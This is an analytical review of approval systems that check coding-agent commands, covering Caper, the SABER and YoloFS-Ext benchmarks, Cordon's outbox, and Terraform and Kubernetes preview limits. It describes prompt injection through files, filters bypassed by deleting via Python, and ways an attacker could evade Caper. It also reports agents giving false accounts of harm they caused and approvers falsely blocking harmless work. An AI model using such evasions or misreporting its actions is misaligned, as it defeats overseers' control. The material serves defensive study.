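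### Two sets of tasks

The larger set comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which has 716 tasks in which an agent works on a software project that contains some danger. In some tasks, a file or a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions. In others, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a risky method, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would be enough. The remaining tasks contain a warning, for example in a README file, that the requested action would be unsafe in this project. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell.

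SABER's scoring uses fixed rules to check for harmful commands and changes, and a language model to check for harm the rules miss. Wu and colleagues found that the rules sometimes flagged harmless commands. For example, a search for the word "scp" in a file counted as running `scp`, a program that copies files between computers. They corrected such errors and rescored every system, which lowered Caper's harm rate from 9.0% to 6.7%. Caper had the lowest rate both before and after the correction.

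Hu and colleagues reported much higher rates of harm, from 54.7% to 84.7% across 13 models run without an approver. They left out runs in which the agent failed at the task or refused without good reason, so their percentages aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues.

SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, so it can't measure false blocks. To measure them, Wu and colleagues built YoloFS-Ext from 13 small projects that Zhong and colleagues had used to test YoloFS. Each request names a tool for the agent to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. In one task, a deployment script copies a web application to a staging folder, and one extra line replaces the contents of `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`.

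Wu and colleagues packaged these operations as a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a longer chain of scripts, and a compiled program without its source code. This produced 102 dangerous tasks. Each also has a harmless version with the same request and command, but the tool does only what the user asked.

As with `make clean` in the two workspaces, an approver that reads only the request and the command can't tell a dangerous task from its harmless twin. If an approver blocks the dangerous task far more often than the twin, it must be using information that isn't in the request or the command. The gap between the two rates therefore measures judgment, and a stricter approver can't widen it just by blocking more.

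An approver that also reads the conversation can sometimes do better, because the agent may have opened the script before proposing to run it.

### Caper against six other systems

The table's last two columns give the share of dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks in which the approver blocked the harmful command and the share of twins in which it blocked the harmless one. All figures in the table are percentages.

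| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harm | Harmful command blocked | Harmless twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 57.4 | 71.6 | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 44.7 | 94.1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 53.1 | 62.7 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 52.1 | 67.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 54.1 | 35.3 | – | – |
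| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 45.5 | 6.9 | 62.7 | 2.0 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 48.6 | 7.8 | 84.3 | 1.0 |

On YoloFS-Ext, the five text-based approvers blocked dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts at almost exactly the same rate. Blocking more commands doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands, the most of any system, but it blocked the harmful command in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks. With TS-Guard, the agent did more harm than with no approver. Perhaps TS-Guard stopped the agent from reading a script that would have made it suspicious.

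The comparison within Claude Code is fairer than most because the agent, the harness and the approving model were the same. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. However, Caper's approver also has different instructions and sees earlier tool outputs, so the reduction may not be due only to seeing effects. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures reflect auto mode's design better than the product that Anthropic's customers use.

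Caper made the agent safer on SABER, but the agent safely completed fewer tasks, 48.6% compared with 57.4% without approval. The share of tasks in which it refused or paused to ask the user before causing any harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Some of these refusals and pauses were probably right, because SABER includes requests that the agent shouldn't carry out as written. The published rates also imply that the share of tasks ending with neither harm nor a safe outcome rose from about 14% to 25%. In those runs, the agent presumably got stuck or gave up when it could have continued safely.

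Every other system in the test also reduced safe completion. Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of SABER tasks and about a quarter of all commands. Without twins, there is no way to know how many of those blocks were false.

Caper reduced some kinds of harm much more than others. Information leaks fell from 27.2% of the relevant tasks to 4.3%, and code tampering from 16.7% to 2.6%. File destruction fell only from 14.9% to 10.6%. Data destruction fell from 27.3% to 14.3%, slightly above auto mode's 13.0%. A deleted file is one of the easiest effects to show, but a command like `rm -rf data/` already makes the deletion obvious. The approver's difficulty is more likely to be deciding whether the user wanted it.

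The SABER comparison also leaves out some tasks. Wu and colleagues counted only tasks for which every approval system had a final verdict. Judging by their figures for each kind of harm, 580 of the 682 tasks remained, and 37 of the 84 file destruction tasks were excluded. It's unclear why, but Hu and colleagues mention that an agent can damage its workspace so badly that the run can't continue. If that happened here, the comparison may have left out some of the worst outcomes.

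### Text, predictions and observed effects

Much of Caper's success could have come from using a capable model as the approver rather than from showing it effects. To test this, Wu and colleagues kept GPT-5.6 Luna as the approver on YoloFS-Ext and varied the information it received. They also repeated part of the test with a weaker model.

| What the approver saw | Harm | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
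| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the changed lines in files | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Weaker approver: dialogue and command | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker approver: the same with observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

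An approver that saw only the command reacted mostly to its form. It blocked every harmless twin that the agent ran as `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 that the agent ran as `make go`, even though the tools did the same jobs in each case. The approver seems to have distrusted unknown scripts and programs and trusted make, which is reasonable in general but a poor way to predict what these tools would do.

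Adding the dialogue reduced harm, but mainly made the approver more cautious. The approver now blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins. A user of such a system would be fairly safe but often unable to run a script.

To predict effects, a model read the command and followed the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. It could not read compiled programs. Harm fell to 3.9% (4 of 102 tasks), compared with 7.8% (8 tasks) for observed effects, a difference that could easily be chance. The approver wrongly blocked 63 harmless twins with predictions and one with observations, a difference far too large to be chance.

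The unreadable programs explain only part of this. When given predictions, the approver blocked all 24 harmless twins that used a compiled program, but it also blocked half of the other 78, whose code the predictor could read. Wu and colleagues think a prediction leaves the approver uncertain, which seems plausible because the predictor may have misread the script.

A better predictor might reduce these false blocks without running anything. The experiment tested one predictor with limits on how much it could read, so it doesn't show how well forecasting could work in general. There seems to be room for improvement, particularly for readable scripts.

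The amount of detail in a preview also matters. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the effects report, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The increase came entirely from tools that overwrote a file, which caused harm in 10 tasks instead of 3, while harm from deletions stayed about the same. Without the changed lines, the report shows only that an overwritten file's size has changed, and many legitimate tools also change file sizes.

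The most surprising result in the table is that the approver did better than in Caper's normal arrangement when it saw the effects but not the user's request. It allowed harm in one task and blocked no harmless twins. YoloFS-Ext probably doesn't test whether approvers need to know what the user asked for, because its hidden damage is always outside the request, and replacing a source file with `// removed` looks wrong whatever the user wanted. The full dialogue may even have given the approver reasons to excuse the damage.

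Wu and colleagues had also removed the most ambiguous cases, 39 tasks in which the tool copied files and then deleted the originals, because the request could have called for moving the files. When they gave two models the complete code and file changes, both judged all the remaining tasks and twins correctly in three attempts each. YoloFS-Ext is therefore a good test of whether an approver can see the damage, but its tasks make it easy to tell damage from what the user wanted.

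Approvers in real use also face the second problem, which caused most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. The improvement on YoloFS-Ext doesn't show how often a preview would correct such mistakes. SABER is closer to ordinary requests, but when Wu and colleagues ran their approver on it without evidence, they reported only the approver's cost and speed, not how much harm it let through. It is therefore unclear how much of Caper's improvement on SABER came from seeing effects.

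### A separate comparison of predictions and trial runs

No independent team appears to have replicated Caper's results. The nearest outside evidence comes from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. It compares predicted effects with effects from a sandbox on HarnessAudit, a set of digital office tasks, using the open model Qwen3.5-27B as the agent. In the main conditions, a check could reject a proposed action and send it back to the agent for revision.

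The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the agent stayed within its permitted tools, data and information flows. Because it isn't a harm rate, only the direction of the results can be compared with those from Caper.

| Feedback on the proposed action | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Predicted effects | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Effects observed in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
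| Irrelevant text in place of the prediction's content | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Prediction with its meaning inverted | 90.1 | 13.7 |

As on YoloFS-Ext, predictions and observations improved safety by about the same amount. Inverted predictions, which are useless as feedback, raised the safety score even more, to 90.1, and would have ranked best in an evaluation that reported only that score. But they almost eliminated useful work, presumably because the check kept rejecting good actions.

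These results make it harder to attribute any improvement in safety to the content of a preview. Being stopped and asked to try again may by itself make an agent safer, or just less active. HarnessAudit has no harmless twins, so the comparison can't confirm that observed effects reduce false blocks. The lower completion score with sandbox feedback doesn't suggest that they do, though the score combines many causes of failure. On YoloFS-Ext, the agent safely completed 60.8% of dangerous tasks with either kind of evidence.

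### A weaker approver

Giving previews to a cheaper, weaker approver can increase harm, as the last two rows of the Caper comparison show. With observed effects, the weaker model's false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, almost as far as the stronger model's, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The rise from 26 tasks to 34 could be chance, so it's safer to conclude only that the evidence didn't reduce harm. Harm rose from 7.7% to 30.8% when the tool was a readable script, but fell from 29.2% to 16.7% when it was a compiled program.

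A likely reason is that the weaker approver had been blocking about half of all commands out of suspicion, which caught some harmful ones, and the effects report removed that suspicion. The approver then allowed harmful commands when it didn't recognize the damage shown in the report. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* describes a similar case in an office task, where an agent received a prediction of zero risk and went ahead without checking further.

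A team that adds previews to an existing approver should therefore measure harm as well as false blocks. Users will notice fewer false blocks because their scripts will run again, but they won't notice more missed damage until it affects something they need.

### Whether an agent can judge its own effects

YoloFS relies on the agent to notice damage and return to an earlier snapshot, instead of having a separate approver for each command. Wu and colleagues tested this on the 102 dangerous tasks. The agent went back at least once in 66 of them, and 3 of those runs ended in harm. It never went back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent nearly always repaired the damage it recognized, so most of the harm came from damage it failed to recognize.

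The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS, compared with 40.2% when Caper ran inside the same harness. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how Caper blocks a command. It undoes only the offending command and gives the agent a message explaining what was wrong with it. An agent that discovers the damage alone has to work out which command to undo and what was wrong with it.

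Zhong and colleagues reported a more encouraging result when they gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 tasks with hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the agent prevented the damage in one task, by decompiling a program and asking the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. For instance, after a supposed code formatter deleted two documents, the agent investigated, returned to the earlier snapshot and only then read the script.

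In the other 3 tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original `src/`. The agent mentioned the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In another task, an installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults, and the agent considered the change safe and expected.

Zhong and colleagues count harm as prevented in all 11 tasks, because the changes were still in the staging area and the user could have rejected them. Wu and colleagues judge the state that the agent would hand to the user, so they would count the last 3 tasks as harm. By Wu and colleagues' standard, harm occurred in 3 of 11 tasks (27%) in Zhong and colleagues' study and 36 of 102 (35%) in their own. These rates are compatible, given how few tasks the first study had.

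The studies also used different models and tasks. Wu and colleagues' agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, an inexpensive model. Their tasks didn't include a script that copied files and deleted the originals, which was one of the cases Zhong and colleagues' agent got wrong. Nobody in either study reviewed the staged changes as a user would, so neither study shows how much of the remaining damage a user would have caught.

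Wu and colleagues conclude that something outside the agent should judge its changes before they become lasting. The case for judging early is strong where secrets are involved because, as they point out, an agent can't recall a password it has sent. On SABER, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no approval, 21.2% against 19.7%. However, their version of YoloFS lacked the permission prompts for sensitive files that the real system relies on to prevent leaks.

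The case for an outside judge is less certain, because the judges weren't equally capable. GLM-5.3-Flash judged its own work with YoloFS, while GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge with Caper. Wu and colleagues' weaker approver was also separate from the agent and saw the effects before the commit, but 33.3% of its tasks ended in harm, close to YoloFS's 35.3%. A judge's ability may therefore matter as much as its independence. Testing this would require the same model to judge effects both as the agent and as an outside judge.

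### Reports from real use

Tests can show that hidden effects mislead approvers, but not how often this happens outside a laboratory. Zhong and colleagues looked for evidence in 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents misusing files. Most were GitHub issues, and others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities. They covered 13 agent products. Of the reports, 158 described confirmed harm to somebody, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

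The researchers read 100 reports to define their categories. An agent then labeled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its labels and refined the definitions. A report could have several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The model chose an action that didn't match the user's intent | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| A filter judged the command's text and missed its effect | 52 |
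| An approval prompt didn't tell the user enough | 31 |

The 52 reports about filters include two problems. Some filters blocked a command, but the agent achieved the same effect another way. For example, a filter that blocks `rm` doesn't stop a Python program from deleting the file. Other filters allowed a command that looked safe, but its arguments or the code behind it did something else. A preview would help with both problems because it would show the deletion whichever command caused it.

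The 31 reports about prompts describe the same difficulty for people. In one case, the prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in that file. Some commands were so long that the user had little chance of understanding them.

These reports confirm that the problem exists in ordinary use, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. People write about an agent deleting their work, but rarely about a filter preventing it. Without the number of successful blocks or harmless commands, nobody can calculate a failure rate. People who post on GitHub also probably differ from other users, and some reports came from security researchers looking for weaknesses.

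Judging by the counts, previews would also probably solve only part of the problem. In the 80 cases of automatic approval, nobody was checking the actions, so a preview would have helped only if an approver had been added too. And when a model pursues the wrong goal, such as deleting files that the user asked it to archive, the effect may already be clear from the command without a preview.

There is some evidence that agents need help to notice damage. In 68% of the incidents and attacks where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. In 21% it recognized the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account. These agents usually had no list of their actions' effects, so the figures don't contradict the 8 corrections out of 11 in the YoloFS test.

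### How far the results reach

The gap in false blocks between predictions and observations is large enough that considerable uncertainty about the exact rates would not erase it. Wu and colleagues ran each task once per system, and a model may decide differently on another attempt. Their 95% confidence interval for Caper's false blocks is 0.2% to 5.3%. For harm, the interval is 4.0% to 14.7% on YoloFS-Ext, well below the 26.7% to 44.9% on YoloFS. These intervals understate the uncertainty, because the 102 tasks are variations on 13 projects and a model that misjudges one variation may misjudge the others.

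The 1.0% also counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. Caper blocked some command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, so at least five twins had some command blocked. An agent that runs hundreds of ordinary commands a day could meet more false blocks than you would expect from the 1.0%.

Wu and colleagues designed Caper, extended the benchmark on which it did best (YoloFS-Ext) and revised the scoring of the other (SABER). They took precautions, such as publishing results under the original SABER rules and scoring YoloFS-Ext from the final files without a language model. But the tasks still suit Caper, because all the hidden harm in YoloFS-Ext is to files in the workspace, where Caper looks for changes, and happens as soon as the command runs.

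An attacker who knew about Caper could avoid both conditions. A malicious script might check for a network connection and do nothing harmful without one, or it might spread the damage over several commands that look harmless individually. Wu and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities, but neither benchmark includes such an attacker. Their results apply to mistakes and to hidden harm that isn't tailored to the approver.

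The results also come from trial runs, so they may not carry over to plans and dry runs. No published study appears to have tested whether an agent or a separate model makes better approval decisions with a Terraform plan than with the command or the edited configuration. Among the closest work, *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) uses plans to grade an agent's repairs, counting a repair as correct if the plan shows no remaining differences. Alsaid and colleagues recommend requiring a plan for every repair that affects permissions or networks, and rejecting repairs that can't produce one, but they base this advice on their study of faulty repairs and did not test it as an approval system.

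*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer to classifying changes by effect. The researchers had language models label proposed infrastructure changes as destructive if they would destroy or replace a resource that holds data. The models read the edits, not a computed plan. The researchers checked the labels against 240 changes that people had classified, but only three were destructive, so they treat the results for that label as tentative. A useful test of plans would need many more destructive changes, each paired with a harmless change that looks the same in the configuration. Such pairs are easy to construct in Terraform, where editing one value can update a server in place and editing another can replace it.

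## Effects outside the system that a preview does not show

The hidden damage in Wu and colleagues' YoloFS-Ext tasks was all to files in the workspace, where Caper could see it. An agent that works for a company often changes things elsewhere as well. Suppose an employee asks an agent to refund order 7315, which cost $80. The agent proposes `python3 refund.py 7315`, and the script works like this:

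```
set order 7315 to "refunded"
ask the payment provider to return $80 to the customer
if the provider accepts:
    email the customer that the money is on its way
otherwise:
    set order 7315 to "refund failed"
    email the customer to ask for bank details
```

The first line also sets off a trigger, code that the database runs automatically when certain rows change. This trigger deducts the 80 loyalty points the customer earned with the order.

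The order and the points are in the company's own database, so a trial run can change them and a rollback can restore them. The payment and the email are external effects. If the trial run makes the payment, the customer has the money before anyone has approved the refund. If it skips the payment, the script never gets the provider's reply, which it needs to choose between the two emails. The preview then omits the payment and everything that depends on it.

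Paying the refund and then rolling back the database is worse than doing neither. The order would go back to "paid", the company's records would show no refund, and another employee might send the money a second time.

### The output commit problem

Crash-recovery researchers have dealt with a similar difficulty for decades. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes programs that periodically save their state and restart from a saved state after a crash. This works inside the computer, but it can't undo the printing of a character or recover money that a cash machine has given to a customer.

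Suppose a cash machine crashes just after paying out $100 and restarts from a state it saved a minute earlier. In that state, the $100 is still in the customer's account, so the customer could withdraw it again. Preventing this is known as the output commit problem. Before the machine pays, the system must make sure it can recover the state from which it is paying, whatever fails later.

A recovery system can solve the problem by saving enough information before it sends anything. Saving doesn't help an approver, who is unsure whether the payment should happen at all and must decide before it is sent. Deciding can take much longer than saving. Elnozahy and colleagues treat the delay before an output leaves the system as one of two drawbacks of dealing with the outside world.

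Replies from outside the system cause a related problem. An outside sender may be unable to repeat a message, so recovery systems commonly store each incoming message before the program processes it. After a crash, the program can run again with the stored messages. An approver can't preview a new refund this way, because there is no reply to store until somebody has asked the provider for the money.

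### What each preview shows of the refund

Refund scripts seldom come with a plan or a dry run, so the table assumes that the company's developers have written both. Their plan compares the order's current status with the desired one, and their dry run has the company's server check the request without saving it. The trial run executes the script with network access blocked, and the script treats a failed connection like a refusal by the provider.

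| Effect | Plan | Dry run | Trial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | "Paid" becomes "refunded" | The server would accept the change | "Paid" becomes "refund failed" |
| Loyalty points | Nothing, unless the developers included the trigger | Nothing, because no row changes | 80 points removed |
| Payment | Nothing | Nothing, unless the provider has a dry run too | A failed connection to the provider |
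| Email | Nothing | Nothing | A failed connection to the email service |

The trial run shows the most, but the wrong outcome for the order. Because the network is closed, the script takes the failure branch and tries to send the email about bank details. An approver might reasonably block the command because the refund appears to fail, although the real refund would probably succeed.

The trial run also exposed a fault in the script. If the provider did refuse the refund, the customer would lose 80 points and get no money. Neither the plan nor the dry run would show this.

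Even the row for loyalty points depends on what the trigger does. Changes it makes inside the database are part of the same transaction, so the approver can see them and a rollback removes them. But some databases also let a trigger run a program or contact another service. A trigger that sent the customer's new balance to a marketing company would have another external effect, and nothing in `refund.py` would show it.

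### Scripts attached to Terraform resources

A Terraform plan leaves out some effects because Terraform hands the work to another program. A configuration can attach a script, called a provisioner, to a resource:

```
resource "cloud_server" "web" {
  size = "medium"

  provisioner "local-exec" {
    command = "./register.sh ${self.id}"
  }
}
```

When Terraform creates this server, it also runs `register.sh` on the machine where Terraform is running. The script might add the server to a list, or it might send customers to the new server before anyone has tested it. According to HashiCorp's older documentation, a plan can't model such scripts because they can in principle do anything. *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* advises teams to try every alternative before using a provisioner. An approver who sees a provisioner in the configuration has to read the script it runs,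 as with a Makefile.

A provisioner can also run just before Terraform destroys a resource. Suppose a team uses one to copy a server's logs to an archive. If an agent deletes the server's block from the configuration, it deletes the provisioner too, so Terraform destroys the server without copying the logs. HashiCorp recommends first setting the number of servers to zero, applying that change so that the provisioner runs, and then removing the block. The plans for both methods list the same deletion, but only the second method saves the logs.

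If a script fails while Terraform is creating a server, Terraform by default marks the server as tainted, and the next apply destroys and recreates it. The person who approved the original plan saw only that Terraform would add a server.

Terraform can also start programs that aren't attached to any resource. For instance, HashiCorp documents a command for planning a call to a function on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small programs on demand. The plan can show the approver which function Terraform would call, but what the function does depends on its code.

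### Services that depend on a deleted resource

A plan covers the resources in one configuration, and a company may have hundreds of configurations. HashiCorp recommends dividing a very large configuration into smaller ones that teams can update separately. One configuration can then look up resources that another one created.

Suppose a platform team's configuration contains a message queue, which holds messages until a program collects them. The billing team's application collects invoices from this queue, and its configuration looks up the queue's address. An agent working for the platform team finds no use of the queue in its own project and removes it from the configuration. The plan shows the deletion and ends with "1 to destroy", but it doesn't mention that the billing application, which is in another project, will no longer be able to collect invoices from the queue.

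A trial run wouldn't necessarily help. A copy of the platform team's systems would contain the queue but not the billing application, so nothing in the copy would stop working. The approver could learn more from the live queue's recent traffic. If a program collected a message five minutes ago, somebody still needs the queue. But this check can miss an application that runs only at the end of the month.

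### What Kubernetes does after it saves an object

Kubernetes does much of its work after it has saved an object. Programs called controllers watch for new or changed objects and act on them. If an agent creates an object that specifies a load balancer, which distributes visitors among several servers, a controller may request one from the cloud provider. The load balancer then has a public address and appears on the monthly bill.

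A server-side dry run in Kubernetes doesn't save the object, so the controller doesn't act on it. The approver sees a Service of type `LoadBalancer`, but no address or cost. An experienced engineer can predict both, but may have to read the controller's code to predict the effects of a custom object that only one company uses.

Some admission controllers are webhooks, outside programs that the Kubernetes server contacts over HTTP before it saves an object, as Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains. The server calls them during a dry run too, so a webhook that reserves a network address in another system could reserve a real one during the preview.

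Kubernetes prevents this by requiring each webhook to declare its side effects. The text of the rule, which Materialize, a database company, reproduces in its software documentation, allows two values in the current version:

| Declaration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `None` | The webhook has no side effects |
| `NoneOnDryRun` | The webhook may have side effects in a real request but has none in a dry run |

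An earlier version also accepted `Some` and `Unknown`. A webhook with side effects must also have a way to reconcile them afterward. This matters for real requests as well as dry runs, because a later check may reject a request after the webhook has acted on it.

The declaration is a promise by the webhook's developer. Kopf's *Admission control* shows how a developer makes it in Kopf, a Python framework for Kubernetes controllers. In this invented example, the webhook reserves a network address for a new server:

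```
@kopf.on.validate('servers', side_effects=True)
def check(name, dryrun, **_):
    if not dryrun:
        reserve_address(name)
```

Kopf passes the handler a value, `dryrun`, that is true during a dry run, and the handler has to check it. If the developer forgot the line `if not dryrun`, the declaration would be wrong and every preview would reserve an address. The declaration would also be wrong if the developer left out `side_effects=True`, because Kopf treats a handler as having no side effects by default.

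Kubernetes' guarantee that a dry run has no side effects therefore depends on every webhook's developer declaring side effects truthfully and writing the code correctly. The server can refuse a dry run because of a declared side effect, but it can't detect a false declaration. Clients have the same limitation with tool labels in the Model Context Protocol.

### When making the preview has effects

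Terraform sometimes has to run other programs to compute a plan, and those programs can make changes themselves. HashiCorp's guidance for AI agents describes the plan as the proposal and the apply as the change, which is accurate for most configurations but not when this happens.

The usual cause is a data source, which Terraform uses to look up information such as the newest system image for a server. According to HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data*, Terraform tries to read data sources during planning. If a lookup depends on a value that isn't available yet, Terraform delays the lookup until the apply and shows this in the plan.

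One kind of data source gets its information from a program that the configuration names:

```
data "external" "region" {
  program = ["python3", "pick_region.py"]
}
```

Here `terraform plan` runs `pick_region.py`. HashiCorp's *External Data Source* states that Terraform reruns the program each time it refreshes its record, and that the program should have no observable side effects. Terraform doesn't enforce this, so the program could delete a folder or send a message during the plan.

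People have built such configurations without bad intent. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Only apply data resource for initial create*, johnson.chris described a data source that sent a request to fill a new database with its starting data. This had to happen exactly once, so johnson.chris asked how to stop Terraform from repeating it. Someone replied that Terraform relies on data sources having no side effects and recommended using a managed resource instead. johnson.chris settled on a variable that switched the data source on for the first run and off afterward.

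In another thread, *Conditional run for data.external resource*, a user's program called a service that would reject a second identical call. The call contained a random value that Terraform had not yet generated, so the first plan would have postponed the call until the apply. Every later plan would have made the call again, so a team could test the first plan, find it harmless, and not expect the second to call the service.

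This is more likely to matter with agents because they may run plans far more often than people do. InfoQ (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly writes a configuration, runs a plan, looks at the result and changes its approach. If the configuration contains a data source like the one for the new database, the agent could fill the database with duplicate records before proposing anything for approval.

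An attacker could also cause such effects on purpose. HashiCorp's *Security model* warns that a plan in HCP Terraform can execute arbitrary code with access to the same passwords and keys as an apply. For security purposes, it therefore treats permission to plan as equivalent to permission to change the infrastructure. A pull request can start a plan automatically, so a malicious change could send out the company's keys before anyone reviewed it. HCP Terraform doesn't start automatic plans for pull requests from forks (separate copies of a repository), and teams can switch automatic plans off.

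An approval system that relies on plans therefore needs a check before the plan runs. A fixed rule could hold any configuration that adds an external program or an unfamiliar provider until someone who can read the code approves it. Temporary credentials also help because stolen ones soon expire, but a program can do a lot of harm with valid credentials in the few minutes a plan takes.

### Closing the network and simulating replies

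Caper keeps a trial run from affecting the outside world by blocking network access and recording what the command tries to reach. For the refund, Caper would report the failed connection to the payment provider and the files the script had read. It wouldn't report the amount, because the script can send it only after the connection opens, so refunds of $80 and $8,000 would produce the same entry.

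The network also has to be closed in practice, and a configuration mistake can leave it open. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations of its models had reached real organizations.

Many teams leave part of the network open so that commands can download software packages. Wu and colleagues argue that a rollback still works if the sandbox allows access to approved sites, because whatever those sites send back arrives in the container and disappears with it. This is true of downloads, but the address that supplies packages may also accept new ones, and a rollback can't remove a package that the agent has published there. An approval system that opens the network would have to restrict the kinds of requests as well as the sites.

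For real deployments, Wu and colleagues suggest sending the command's traffic to a recording proxy, a program that stands in for outside services and returns placeholder responses. The refund script could then connect and send its whole request, so the approver would see the $80. If the proxy returned a response saying the provider had accepted the request, the script would then write the confirmation email, and the approver could read that too.

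However, the provider's acceptance would be made up. The customer may have closed the card, or the provider may already have returned the money. Caper's report marks each connection as real, attempted or answered by a simulated service, so the approver can tell which results depend on a made-up reply. The harness could also run the script twice, once with an acceptance and once with a refusal, and show both outcomes. This is practical for one call, but a script with ten calls that can each succeed or fail has up to 1,024 combinations of outcomes.

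Caper normally keeps the result of an approved trial run, but the harness can't do this when replies were simulated, because the script may have saved an invented refund number in the database. The harness has to discard the result and run the script again with the real provider, which may reply differently.

### Providers' test modes

A payment provider can simulate its own service's replies much more accurately than a proxy can. Many providers offer a test mode in which developers can send requests with made-up cards and no money moves. A trial run in test mode can show that the request has the right format and that the script handles the reply correctly.

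Test modes usually keep their data separate from real data, so order 7315 may not exist there. In that case, the provider can confirm that this kind of refund would work, but not that this customer's payment is still refundable. A dry run on live data, which Patil and colleagues want online services to offer, could show whether it is.

A test mode also introduces a new way to make a mistake. Often the only difference between a test refund and a real one is the key the script uses, so if the harness supplies the real key, the preview issues a real refund. Keeping the real key out of the sandbox prevents this.

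Email services can capture a message in a test inbox, where the approver can read it as the customer would. The approver can then spot a wrong name or an unfinished template, but can't tell whether the address still belongs to the customer.

### Queuing external effects in Cordon

Another approach lets the agent prepare an external effect but delays it until somebody has approved the whole task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *Cordon*, which sits between the agent and its tools and treats everything the agent does for one request as a single transaction.

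Cordon stages changes to local files much as YoloFS does. Messages, web requests and other outgoing actions go into a queue called the outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results that the content came from, and whether the action has the necessary approval. The rule for committing a task is:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the task, and C combines what the user currently wants, what the agent has permission to do, and the company's policy. E is the task's external effects, W its local writes, and D its local deletions. Cordon may commit a task only if the task satisfies all of C, its external effects are still queued, and its local changes can still be undone.

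Cordon tracks the sources of content in order to catch harm that no single action reveals. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an access key, summarizes the log, and prepares a Slack message from the summary. An approver who saw only the message might not know that it came from a log containing a key, particularly if the summary had reworded or encoded the key. Cordon links the message to the log and can block the message. The same rule might block a harmless summary of that log, since the link doesn't prove that the message contains the key.

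A computer can crash after it sends a queued effect, such as a refund request, but before it records having sent it. This is the output commit problem again, and repeating the request could pay the customer twice. Cordon gives each queued entry an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognize a repeated request. After a crash, Cordon resends a request only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it leaves the case for someone to examine.

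A queue works well for the confirmation email, which needs no reply. The approver can read the final text and address, and Cordon can then send that same message. The refund is harder because which email the script sends depends on the provider's reply. The company could split the script in two, with the first part queuing the payment and marking the order "refund pending". After approval and the provider's reply, the second part would prepare the right email, which might need its own approval. Any program written to use a reply immediately has to be rewritten before it can work with a queue.

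Approval also doesn't ensure that the payment succeeds. Cordon can commit its local changes all at once, but it has to release external effects separately. If the provider refuses a queued refund after Cordon has committed "refunded" to the local records, the company needs a compensating action to correct those records.

### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks in areas such as coding, customer support and office work. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Defenses modeled on existing methods, such as sandboxes and checks on individual tool calls, stopped 14 in time, noticed 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

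The 45 tasks combine nine kinds of defense with five kinds of risk. Only two of the risks involve sending secret information out, which implies 18 tasks. The other three involve changes to sensitive files or large deletions, which a trial run could show without a queue. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence about external effects than the total of 45 suggests. The researchers also designed the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon checks for.

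All 45 tasks were risky, so they couldn't reveal false blocks. Chen and colleagues checked for false blocks using subsets of two standard tests of ordinary work. The agent completed 90.0% of the τ-bench customer service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, and all the Terminal-Bench command-line tasks either way. Cordon evidently doesn't stop most normal work. But these tasks weren't harmless versions of the risky ones, so they don't show whether Cordon can tell a legitimate message from a similar-looking leak.

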